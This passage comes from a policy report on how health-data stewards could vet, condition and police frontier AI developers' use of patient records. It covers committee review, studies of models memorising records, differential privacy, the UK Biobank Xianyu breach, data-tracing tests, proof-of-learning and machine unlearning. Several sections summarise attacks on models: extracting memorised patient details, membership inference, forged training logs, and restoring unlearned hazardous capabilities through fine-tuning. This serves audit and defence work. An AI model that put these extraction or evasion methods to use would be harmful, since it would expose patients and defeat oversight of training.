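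These decisions are difficult partly because people can reasonably disagree about them. One committee member may accept a small privacy risk for a promising cancer study, while another may not. When a committee refuses a project, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. The damage from a harmful project it approves may appear years later and be hard to trace to a particular dataset.

A steward could avoid some of these problems by testing its committee with invented applications. Suppose it mixed 50 applications containing a serious hidden fault with 50 sound ones. A committee that stopped 40 of the faulty applications and 5 of the sound ones would have caught 80% of the faults and wrongly refused 10% of the sound applications. A committee that approved everything would score zero on both measures. The steward could also give the same applications to two panels and see how often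 they agreed.

Such a test would measure only whether reviewers find the kinds of fault its designers thought of. For a frontier model, the designers would need to include faults that health committees have never had to look for.

### A developer asks for 50 million records

A frontier developer might ask a national steward for the de-identified health records of 50 million people to fine-tune its newest general-purpose model, so that doctors and patients can ask the model about symptoms, test results and treatments. Today's access committees could handle some parts of this application much better than others.

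| Step | Questions for the developer | Could the committee judge the answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Which company will control the model, and who will handle the records? | Yes |
| Consent | Do the terms under which hospitals collected the records allow this use? | Yes, with legal advice |
| Purpose | How will patients benefit, and why does the developer need 50 million records? | Partly |
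| Security | Where will training take place, and could the model repeat parts of a record? | The first question, but rarely the second |
| Risk to groups | Will the model give worse advice to some patients? | Partly |
| Dangerous capability | Could the finished model help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon? | No |
| Later uses | What else will people do with the model, and who can stop them? | No |

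The developer would probably pass the identity check easily, since it employs senior researchers and has officials who can sign for it. Consent would be a bigger obstacle. YODA's access agreement, for example, rules out use for commercial interests, although Ross and colleagues admit that "commercial use" is ambiguous. Under a similar rule, the committee might refuse without discussing AI. Roche did something like this on Vivli when it turned down a request to train a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) of colorectal cancer. The listed reason was that legal, contractual or consent terms prevented further sharing.

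If the terms did allow commercial training, the committee would have to decide whether the developer needed so many records. It could ask for a trial run. Suppose the model answered 80% of test questions correctly after training on 1 million records, 84% after 5 million and 85% after 10 million. The benefit of another 40 million would then look small for common illnesses, but it could be larger for rare ones. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 10 of the first million records and about 500 of the full 50 million. A committee with a good statistician could work through this argument and might approve the full set only for rare conditions.

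The committee could also inspect the plans for a secure platform, but few committees have the specialists needed to test whether the finished model had memorised passages from patients' records. A committee could ask for the model's error rates by age, sex and ethnic group, but those figures would cover only the tasks the developer had chosen to test.

It would be unclear whether the committee had the authority, as well as the skills, to assess a model's dangerous capabilities. A model would probably learn little about building weapons from hospital records. If it could help with a cyberattack before the fine-tuning, refusing the records would not remove that ability. The developer could fairly argue that the committee should consider only what the records would add to the model. A court might agree, since the committee's job is to protect patients and ensure that their records are used properly.

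The argument for reviewing the whole model is that almost any single dataset adds little to a system trained on trillions of words. If every steward considered only its own contribution, each could approve its part of a dangerous project, and no one would examine the result. Patients may also care whether their records improve a product that is dangerous in other ways, just as someone might refuse to sell parts to a company whose main product they consider unsafe. A health committee is unlikely to resolve this without an explicit mandate and tests of the model before and after fine-tuning.

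Later uses of the model cause a different problem. Health committees approve a stated purpose, usually for a limited time, and using the data for other research is one of the clearest breaches in the NIH's records. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose. After its release, an insurer might use its clinical knowledge to predict which customers will become ill, and a student might use the model to write an essay. The developer cannot list these uses in advance, so the application gives a committee little to check against its list of permitted purposes.

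A committee today would probably return the application, or refuse it on consent or commercial grounds. The developer could then resubmit, describing the model as a clinical assistant and promising to train it on a secure platform. Committees help honest researchers with their applications, and the same help would show the developer which description was most likely to succeed, even if the model stayed the same.

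The review would improve if the committee required an independent assessment of the model's capabilities before voting. Committees already rely on outside judgement when they ask for an ethics approval letter. A government body that tests advanced models could write the assessment, and the committee would decide what it meant for the use of patients' records. The steward would have to choose the assessor itself and decide beforehand what level of risk is unacceptable. It would also need a new assessment if the developer switched to a more capable model after approval.

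## Setting conditions on the trained model

A committee that approves a training project normally attaches terms to the data, such as a deadline for deletion. These terms also have to cover the model, because its weights can store some passages from the training data well enough for the model to repeat them. A developer could therefore delete every record on time and still keep, sell or publish weights from which other people could recover some of the records.

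### How much of a health record a model can reproduce

Researchers call this memorisation. Li, Qian and colleagues measured it on real hospital notes in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025). They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The training raised the accuracy of the model's first suggested diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8% on test cases. The researchers then gave the model part of a training record and checked whether its response contained 30 consecutive tokens from the original.

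| Tokens of the record in the prompt | Responses with a match before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The original model had presumably never seen these notes, so its matches probably come from standard hospital phrases. The gap between the last two columns is therefore a better measure of what the trained model memorised.

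Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, made up of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, since the paper's example is a signature on a scan report.

Li and colleagues deliberately left the identifying details in the notes. Most stewards would remove them first, but removal is imperfect. In 200 responses that overlapped with the source notes, the researchers found 30 identifying details that their automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family circumstances, that fall outside the standard definition of protected information.

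A steward could not solve the problem by requiring the developer to stop training early. In a related model, memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a medical model, before and after fine-tuning it on exam questions. Of the passages from medical guidelines and abstracts that at least one version reproduced, 50% to 87% were reproduced by both, depending on the text and the length of the prompt. The largest Meditron also reproduced guideline text about twice as often as one a tenth of its size, so frontier models, which are larger still, may memorise more.

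Models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results without any free text, seem to leak much less. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the coded records of 228,508 hospital patients. For one of these models, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. The label was unrelated to the patient's health, so the model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

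On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recovery, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for other patients. A second model, which the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.000 on those patients, so the test can detect strong memorisation. The researchers also prompted the models with the opening of records from patients who had depression. At its best stage of training, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it.

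That comparison with unseen patients is essential because a correct guess about someone's health may come from general medical patterns rather than a memorized record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested another model on the same hospital's data. Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody as having a sensitive condition. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions and was right about 72% of them.

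In one case the model predicted HIV from a low count of certain immune cells, which is reasonable. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from a prompt that included little else except a history of falls. A doctor might suspect the same thing, so to check for memorization, Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing personal details such as age and running the prompt again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may be reproducing one person's data.

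Averages can also hide a serious leak that affects only a few patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues single out people over 85 and people with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, because they are easier to identify. Removing duplicate records is a common precaution, but Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that language models also memorise from passages that are similar but not identical. A near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Hospital notes probably contain many near-copies, since doctors often reuse their earlier text.

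The reassuring results for coded data therefore provide little evidence about doctors' letters. If a frontier developer asked for the full records of 50 million people, those records would include free text, as at Yale, but from thousands of times as many patients. None of these experiments tested free text at that scale.

### What health stewards now require

Three large stewards have written rules for trained models, and they differ most on who may receive one.

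| Steward | Who may receive the trained model | What happens when the project ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Biobank | Anyone, unless the model could reproduce or imitate participants' records | The researcher may keep the model |
| NIH, for generative models trained on controlled genomic data | Only collaborators whom the NIH has also approved | The researcher must delete the model or renew the project |
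| Genomics England | Nobody outside its secure data environment | The model stays inside |

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers own and license what they build. In return, they must give UK Biobank the parameters that the model learned from its data, and UK Biobank can pass these on to other approved researchers. Nobody may share a model that could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones (even synthetic ones) or otherwise replace the data. UK Biobank treats sharing such a model as giving away the data. It also forbids researchers to let participant-level data enter a publicly available generative model, even by accident, such as by posting them on a public code site.

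UK Biobank lets the researcher determine whether a model could reproduce records. This is the weak point, because the researcher may want to share the model and may not know how to test for this.

The NIH's March notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), classes generative models and their parameters as "Data Derivatives", so the existing ban on passing data to unapproved people covers them too. When the NIH asked the public for advice on lasting rules, it described the limits on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause. In December, the NIH (2025) also proposed common requirements for protecting research participants' data more generally.

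Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes of NHS patients, has the strictest rule. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train a model inside the environment, apply it to other data there and export suitable results. They cannot export the model itself, and projects that aim to do so are rejected. The company is reviewing this policy.

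Any of these rules would prevent a frontier developer from training its public chatbot on the steward's data, which is the most likely commercial use. But the rules are meant to protect confidentiality, so the restriction could end even if the model's dangerous capabilities stayed the same. This could happen if a developer showed that its model memorised almost nothing, or if the stewards relaxed their rules, as two of them have suggested they might.

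UK Biobank's rule on returning parameters would also be hard to apply to a frontier model. Fine-tuning can alter every weight, and no developer is likely to hand over its flagship model for other researchers to use. The developer might instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged main model, and return only that.

British policy is also moving towards keeping genomic data on controlled platforms. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) sets out how the government expects the data holders it funds to decide on access, including requests from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) says the safeguards include secure data environments and controls on international access. The guidance is not a licensing law for AI, but a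 steward that keeps its data on such a platform has a chance to inspect a model before anyone exports it.

### Testing a model before it leaves

Ordinary output checks do not work on models. Staff can see that a table describes only three patients, but they cannot tell by looking at millions of weights whether the weights contain someone's record. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from an eight-month British project, reports that some secure environments were unsure how to handle such models and so did not allow them at all.

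GRAIMATTER's alternative is for staff to attack the model themselves. They can try to find out whether a particular person was in the training data (membership inference) or to learn something new about that person (attribute inference). Membership alone can reveal that someone has a stigmatised illness if everyone in the dataset has it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model questions. A white-box attack also uses details of how the model works, so it is more likely to succeed.

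Before training begins, the steward should set aside some records that the developer never sees. Staff can then check whether the model behaves differently on those records than on the ones it was trained on.

A later project, SACRO, extended and simplified these tools, according to the output-checking guide *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Its software package, *SACRO-ML*, assesses the risk of a researcher's training settings and simulates attacks on the finished model. HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a similar procedure at a working secure environment. A technical expert attacks the model and writes a report quantifying the risk. Staff consider the report alongside a form that the researchers complete at the start of the project and update as the project changes.

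*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the checks to the whole project, from design to release. Its framework has 28 recommendations, each assigned to a named role. It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do, so a steward can focus on the riskiest models.

A few types of model store training examples as part of how they work, so they should not leave as files. For these, the *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) recommends either anonymising the data first or letting trusted users query the model through a controlled service. Frontier developers could accept the second option fairly easily, since many already sell online access and keep their weights private. The service could also monitor for suspicious behaviour, such as many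 nearly identical questions. But controlled access would not remove the risk, because Li and colleagues recovered patients' details with prompts alone.

A model that passes the tests has resisted only the attacks that staff tried. GRAIMATTER found that safe thresholds vary with the data and the type of model, and that the results need expert interpretation. It also listed transfer learning as an area that needed more research. In transfer learning, a developer adapts an existing model to new data, as a frontier developer would do with health records.

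### Withholding GP records until checks exist

A steward can enforce a condition by withholding data until it is met. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that participants' GP (family doctor) records would not be available on UK Biobank's platform until it had output checks. UK Biobank cites this agreement as a reason it was already developing an automated system before the April 2026 breach. In June, it expected to introduce the system in early 2027.

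Researchers wanted the GP records and could not use them on the platform until UK Biobank had built the checks, so nobody had to detect a violation or go to court to enforce this condition. But the agreement covered only the GP records. UK Biobank continued to offer its other data on the platform without an output check, so the condition could not prevent a leak of those data.

A steward could use the same approach with a frontier developer by requiring a security inspection and an agreed test plan before it supplies any records. It could also supply the records in stages. The developer might receive 1 million, train a trial model and let the steward's experts attack it. If the model leaked too much, the steward would withhold the other 49 million. The steward has much less leverage once the developer has all the data, so promises about later conduct are harder to secure.

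### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

A steward could also require a training method that limits how much the model can reveal about any one patient. Differential privacy provides such a limit. Suppose that two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them lacks a single patient. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results and whichever dataset comes first,

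P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D gives one of the results in S. Under the formula, adding or removing one patient can change this probability only slightly. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

The table's figures apply when δ is zero and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the data. The last column is for publishing a count of patients with a disease, with random noise added, which is a much simpler task than training a model.

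| ε | Highest certainty the attacker can reach | Average error in the published number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 patients |
| 1 | 73% | 1 patient |
| 8 | 99.97% | About 0.1 patients |

An average error of 10 in a patient count makes the count useless for a disease with 10 patients, though it hardly matters for one with 50,000. Private training causes a similar problem in models, because it limits how far each patient's record can move the weights and then adds noise to every update. The noise tends to obscure rare conditions first, which are the ones that could best justify a developer's request for 50 million records.

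Adding noise for privacy also reduces accuracy more in training than in a single count, because each of the thousands of training updates uses up part of the privacy allowance. Strong protection may make a model too inaccurate to be useful. A larger dataset reduces the problem, since the same noise matters less when more patients contribute to each update.

The contract would have to say whether the guarantee applies to each document or to each patient. Suppose a patient has 50 letters in the dataset and the developer sets ε at 0.1 for each letter. For the patient as a whole, ε could be as high as 5, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to 148, compared with 1.1 for a single letter. The steward should therefore require a guarantee for each patient.

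A steward that required differential privacy would also have to check the training itself, because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights. Differential privacy limits only what the model learns from any individual record. If thousands of records teach the same dangerous skill, it does little to stop the model from learning that skill.

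### Which conditions a data contract could carry

A contract is most useful for conditions that the developer can meet on its own and the steward can check. Conditions on a frontier model vary widely in this respect.

| Condition | What the contract could require | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Use of the records only in a named clinical model | Customers have not signed the contract |
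| Security | An inspection before delivery, and no release of the weights | The steward needs continuing access to the developer's systems |
| Evaluation before release | An independent report on the model's capabilities | The developer can release a version trained without the records |
| Royalties | A fixed fee or a share of revenue | Payment does not make the model safer |
| Expiry | Deletion of the model by a set date | The developer may have built other models from it |

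Most of the other conditions depend on the ban on releasing weights. Once anyone can download the model, the steward has no contract with the people who use it, and the developer cannot take the file back. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can write the permitted purpose into its terms of use and close the accounts of customers who break them. The steward would still depend on the developer to do this, so it should ask for regular reports and the right to audit them.

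Royalties are the easiest condition to write, and the public trust that Chan and colleagues propose would collect them. But the parties would have to agree on what the data are worth. If a steward supplied a thousandth of a model's training text and the model earned $10 billion, a share based on volume would be $10 million. The data's value also depends on how the model is used, since the same health records might account for nearly all the revenue from a clinical product and almost none from a coding tool. A health steward would also have to check that patients' consent allows it to charge for commercial use.

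Independent evaluation would do the most to reveal dangerous capabilities. The committee's choice of assessor and its limit on risk should be binding under the contract. The contract should also require the assessor's report before the developer's own staff start using the model.

But the contract would cover only the model trained on the steward's data. If a clinical version of a chatbot failed the assessment, the developer could discard it and release the original chatbot, which might be just as dangerous. Preventing that would take a law or a regulator with authority over the model itself.

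Expiry dates work well for a small academic model, and the NIH already requires researchers to delete generative models when a project closes. A frontier developer would be far more reluctant to delete a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It might also have used the model to write training data for its successor, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Few developers would sign a contract that covered every later model trained on such output. A more realistic clause would require the developer to confine everything the model learns from the records to an adapter, use the adapter only for the clinical service and delete it on the expiry date.

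## Checking compliance and acting on breaches

Every institution that used UK Biobank's data had signed a contract forbidding it to sell or pass on the records. In April 2026 UK Biobank learned from a stranger's email that people were breaking these contracts. A steward that puts conditions on a frontier model would face the same two problems of finding out about a breach and having a remedy that still works once it has found one.

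### The UK Biobank breach

On April 14 an unnamed researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported in June. One advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their diagnosis codes.

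The records had no names, but staff could match them to the files UK Biobank had supplied to particular projects. They traced one listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's credentials, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also got access through a registered researcher's account.

In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital then obtained a dataset from the seller, and UK Biobank matched it to a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. The committee could not explain how the Beijing identifiers had ended up in the listing. It also warned that its whole account relied heavily on what the institutions had said, which it had little chance to verify.

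The export was easy because the platform had no output check. UK Biobank had marked its own files as non-downloadable, but someone who copied participants' records into a new file could export that file as a research result. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank also paid for internet monitoring, which missed all the listings. An independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the email.

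UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals, as well as Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital. It said it might reconsider the bans on Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when the investigation ended. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. At the government's request, UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers on April 23, which ended running analyses. By May 22, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing from the study.

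### Data that had already left

Closing the platform could not bring back the files that researchers had downloaded in earlier years. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the rules changed in 2024. About 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies, although their agreements had expired. About 200 others had exemptions that let them keep downloading after the change.

medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, from a group that campaigns for patient confidentiality, concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. That is a fair reading of 700 out of 1,500, but the true rate is uncertain. Some institutions may have deleted the files and ignored the paperwork. On the other hand, about 1,200 projects could still lawfully hold downloads in April 2026, so the share of institutions that had missed a deadline may be higher than half.

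medConfidential also objects that the review left out more than 500 occasions on which participants' data had appeared online. Many researchers publish their computer code, and some had uploaded data along with it by mistake. The committee did discuss this problem, and recommended removing old downloads to reduce it, but gave no count of the incidents. medConfidential adds that the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in one day, and no other staff, with UK Biobank's own lawyer as its secretary. These are reasonable objections to calling the review "comprehensive and forensic", as UK Biobank had promised it would be, though they don't contradict its account of how the data left the platform.

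UK Biobank says that it now scans the internet daily for misplaced data and has suspended a major American university because one of its researchers was careless. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026), UK Biobank's chief executive told participants in March that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. That is somewhat reassuring, but UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from a tip-off, so it might not hear about a re-identification.

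### The slow reopening

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first. Manual output checks would follow later in the year and automated ones by early 2027, although according to a timetable in the committee's report, developers would finish the automated part between April and June.

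UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the conditions for re-opening the platform. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to approve. Each project and institution also had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions. The platform was still shut in mid-September.

Collins announced on October 22 that an independent security firm had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approvals, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice from November 26, describes the dataset as reopening and advertises a December 16 talk on the stages of the reopening. Access was therefore returning, or about to return, more than seven months after the closure.

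UK Biobank can use the requirement to be up to date to get the missing confirmations, because an institution that wants access again must first account for its old files. The requirement doesn't put pressure on an institution that has finished its research, and a confirmation doesn't prove that the institution deleted the files. The access agreement allows UK Biobank to audit deletion, and the committee recommended audits aimed at the riskiest cases. But even a thorough auditor can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a drive at home.

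Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the breach to argue that stewards rely too much on review before access and should keep overseeing the data for as long as anyone is using it. For a frontier developer, this oversight would have to include the training run and the resulting model.

### Testing a model for the steward's data

UK Biobank could trace the listings because the identifiers in each project's files were different. A model does not keep its training data as a file, so a steward that suspects a developer of using its records needs marks that survive training. Chan and colleagues suggest that their public data trust could hide secret signatures in its data for this purpose. One way to run such a test would be:

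1. The steward writes 20 pairs of short, meaningless passages.
2. It tosses a coin for each pair, hides one passage in the dataset and keeps the other secret.
3. When a suspect model appears, it measures how probable the model finds each passage.
4. It counts the pairs in which the model gives the hidden passage the higher probability.

A model that wasn't trained on the dataset would have an even chance of favouring the hidden passage in each pair. The chance of it favouring 18 or more out of 20 would be about 1 in 5,000. A score that high is much better evidence that the developer used the dataset than the model's apparent knowledge of the steward's subject, which could have come from other sources.

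The difficulty is getting the model to memorize the passages. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Their test could not detect medium-length sentences, even after 100 repetitions. When longer sentences were repeated 1,000 times, the test ranked a hidden sentence as more likely to have been in the training data than an unused one about 75% of the time.

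A developer that removes duplicates before training would delete most of those repetitions, perhaps without knowing what they were. Varying the wording slightly might help, because models also memorise from near-copies. Frontier models may memorise more, but few outsiders can run this experiment on one. Fake passages are also a problem in a health dataset, where a researcher might mistake an invented patient for a real one.

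Membership tests don't require the steward to plant anything in the data. In the simplest version, the steward checks whether the model predicts a real record unusually well, which might mean that it was trained on that record. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing old text with newer text, so the tests were partly detecting the text's age.

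In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a more powerful method, training many comparison models with and without particular examples. It scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No steward could afford to train dozens of comparison models at frontier scale.

A steward usually wants to know about a whole dataset, however, and weak evidence from each record can add up. If a test is right 52% of the time, it should give about 5,200 correct answers over 10,000 independent records, whereas guessing would give between 4,900 and 5,100 in 95% of cases. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind in *LLM Dataset Inference*.

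Testing whether a model was trained on particular data requires a fair comparison. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that an accuser normally can't tell how often a test would wrongly accuse an innocent developer, because nobody has a copy of the same model trained without the data. They consider randomly planted passages one of the few sound methods, and also accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long text as evidence. A steward could make a similar comparison using records it chose at random and set aside before training.

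All these tests are easier with the exact probabilities the model gives to words, which developers often hide from customers. A licensed developer could agree to provide these probabilities, but a court might have to order a developer that bought stolen records to do so.

### Checking the training record

Tests on the finished model can show that a developer used a steward's data. They can't show that it used nothing else, which is what a public trust would need to know if developers had promised to train only on its collection. For that, Chan and colleagues turn to proof-of-learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer keeps a log of the run, and the steward repeats parts of it:

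1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint.
2. It records which data it used between checkpoints, in what order and with what settings.
3. The steward picks some of these intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training with the recorded data.
4. It compares its result with the developer's next checkpoint.

The steward can repeat a random sample of intervals instead of the whole run. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer used undeclared data in 50 of them. Repeating 10 intervals at random gives about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50. Repeating 50 raises the chance to 93% and uses 5% of the original computing. If the original computing cost $200 million, this check would cost $10 million, so the contract would have to make the developer pay.

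The comparison in the final step can't be exact. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which produces small differences that grow as training continues, so the steward has to tolerate some mismatch. A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues produced convincing false logs with much less computation than earlier attacks needed, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

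Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close some of these gaps in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their approach, proof-of-training-data, requires the developer to commit to its data and to a random number that fixes the order of training, so the developer can't choose a convenient order later. It can make these commitments by publishing a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

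The other safeguard works because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. If the log lists certain documents between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them better than comparable documents from elsewhere in the run. If it doesn't, the developer probably never trained on the listed documents. The verifier can check this by running the model on the documents, which takes far less compute than repeating the training.

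In experiments on small language models, Choi and colleagues caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. A small amount of undeclared data is harder to catch, which is a serious gap for a health steward. If the developer used the steward's whole collection in one of 1,000 training intervals, a steward that repeated 50 of them would have a 5% chance of choosing the right one.

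The verifier also needs the weights and data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets, so a government laboratory or secure facility would be a more realistic verifier than a hospital committee. These methods suit training on a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training material, so the developer would also have to log every attempt and reward. As of 2023, nobody had shown that proof-of-training-data works on a frontier run, and the research gives little reason to expect that a steward could impose it without the developer's help.

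### Bans, damages and prosecutions

Once a steward has evidence of a breach, its quickest remedy is to cut off access. UK Biobank cut off the hospitals within days, without waiting for a court. But a frontier developer that has already trained its model would lose only future access, which may not matter to it for years.

Damages are slower, and the steward normally has to prove its loss, which is difficult for a charity that does not sell its data for profit. The access agreement could instead fix a sum in advance for each kind of breach. English courts will enforce such a clause unless the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, a test the Supreme Court set in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). A steward has a strong interest in keeping patients' trust, so it could probably justify a large sum.

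It is harder to act against a person who never signed the contract. In Britain, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The Oversight Committee says that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, made enquiries about a possible offence of this kind after the Xianyu listings. The maximum penalty is a fine, which would be difficult to collect from a seller in China.

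### Orders to delete a model

None of these remedies takes away what a developer gained from the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has done that in several cases by making companies delete what they built from data they had obtained or used improperly.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
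| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos | Photos, and the facial recognition models built with them |
| WW International, 2022 | Collecting children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Images, and any models or algorithms derived from them |

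These orders establish that a regulator can treat a model as the product of wrongly used data, but they are limited precedents for frontier AI. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed, and most of the other companies settled, so no court tested the orders in a contested case. The models were also narrow products that a company could delete without going out of business. An order to delete a flagship model used by millions of people would meet much stronger resistance, and a judge might well consider it disproportionate if only a thousandth of the training data had been wrongly used.

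The FTC also acts for consumers under American law. A British steward could complain to the FTC but could not make it act, so a steward that wants deletion as a remedy should write that into the access agreement. The clause would need to cover copies, fine-tuned versions and adapters, or the developer could delete one file and keep another that contains nearly the same thing. A large claim can end without the developer having to delete a model. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required Anthropic to pay the authors and destroy its pirated files, but not to destroy any model.

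### Unlearning part of the data

Deleting a model is a drastic response to one person's withdrawal. The 158 people who had left UK Biobank by late May were about 0.03% of its participants, and more will leave over time. If a developer had to retrain a frontier model from scratch after each withdrawal, it would never finish. Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the effect of particular data with less computation than retraining.

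Some methods remove a record's influence from a model exactly. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes one that divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one record means retraining one model, which takes about 5% or less of the computation needed to retrain all 20. The drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. That may be acceptable for a simple classifier, but a large language model gets much of its ability from training on all the data together.

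Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead. For example, a developer might train the model to predict the unwanted text less well while keeping its performance on other text. This takes little compute, and the model may stop repeating the text when asked, but the information often remains in the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearned models after compressing them by storing their weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general performance retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards.

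Models can also easily regain dangerous knowledge they have unlearned. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, took a model that had unlearned hazardous material with one leading method and recovered most of the hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on 10 unrelated examples. It was much harder to give such capabilities to the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous material. A steward therefore gains far more by refusing the data before training than by asking for unlearning later.

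The steward would also struggle to confirm that a model had unlearned a record. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that training with or without a particular record can produce nearly the same weights. The steward therefore can't tell from the weights whether the developer removed the record, and has to check the procedure the developer followed.

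### Building a model that an owner can leave

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by keeping each owner's contribution separate from the start. FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does this with a mixture of experts, a model divided into parts that specialise in different material. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *FlexOlmo*:

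1. The developer trains a general model on public data and gives a copy to each data owner.
2. Each owner trains a new expert on its own data, next to a frozen copy of the public one, so that all the experts remain compatible.
3. The owner sends back only the expert's weights, and the developer adds them to the shared model.
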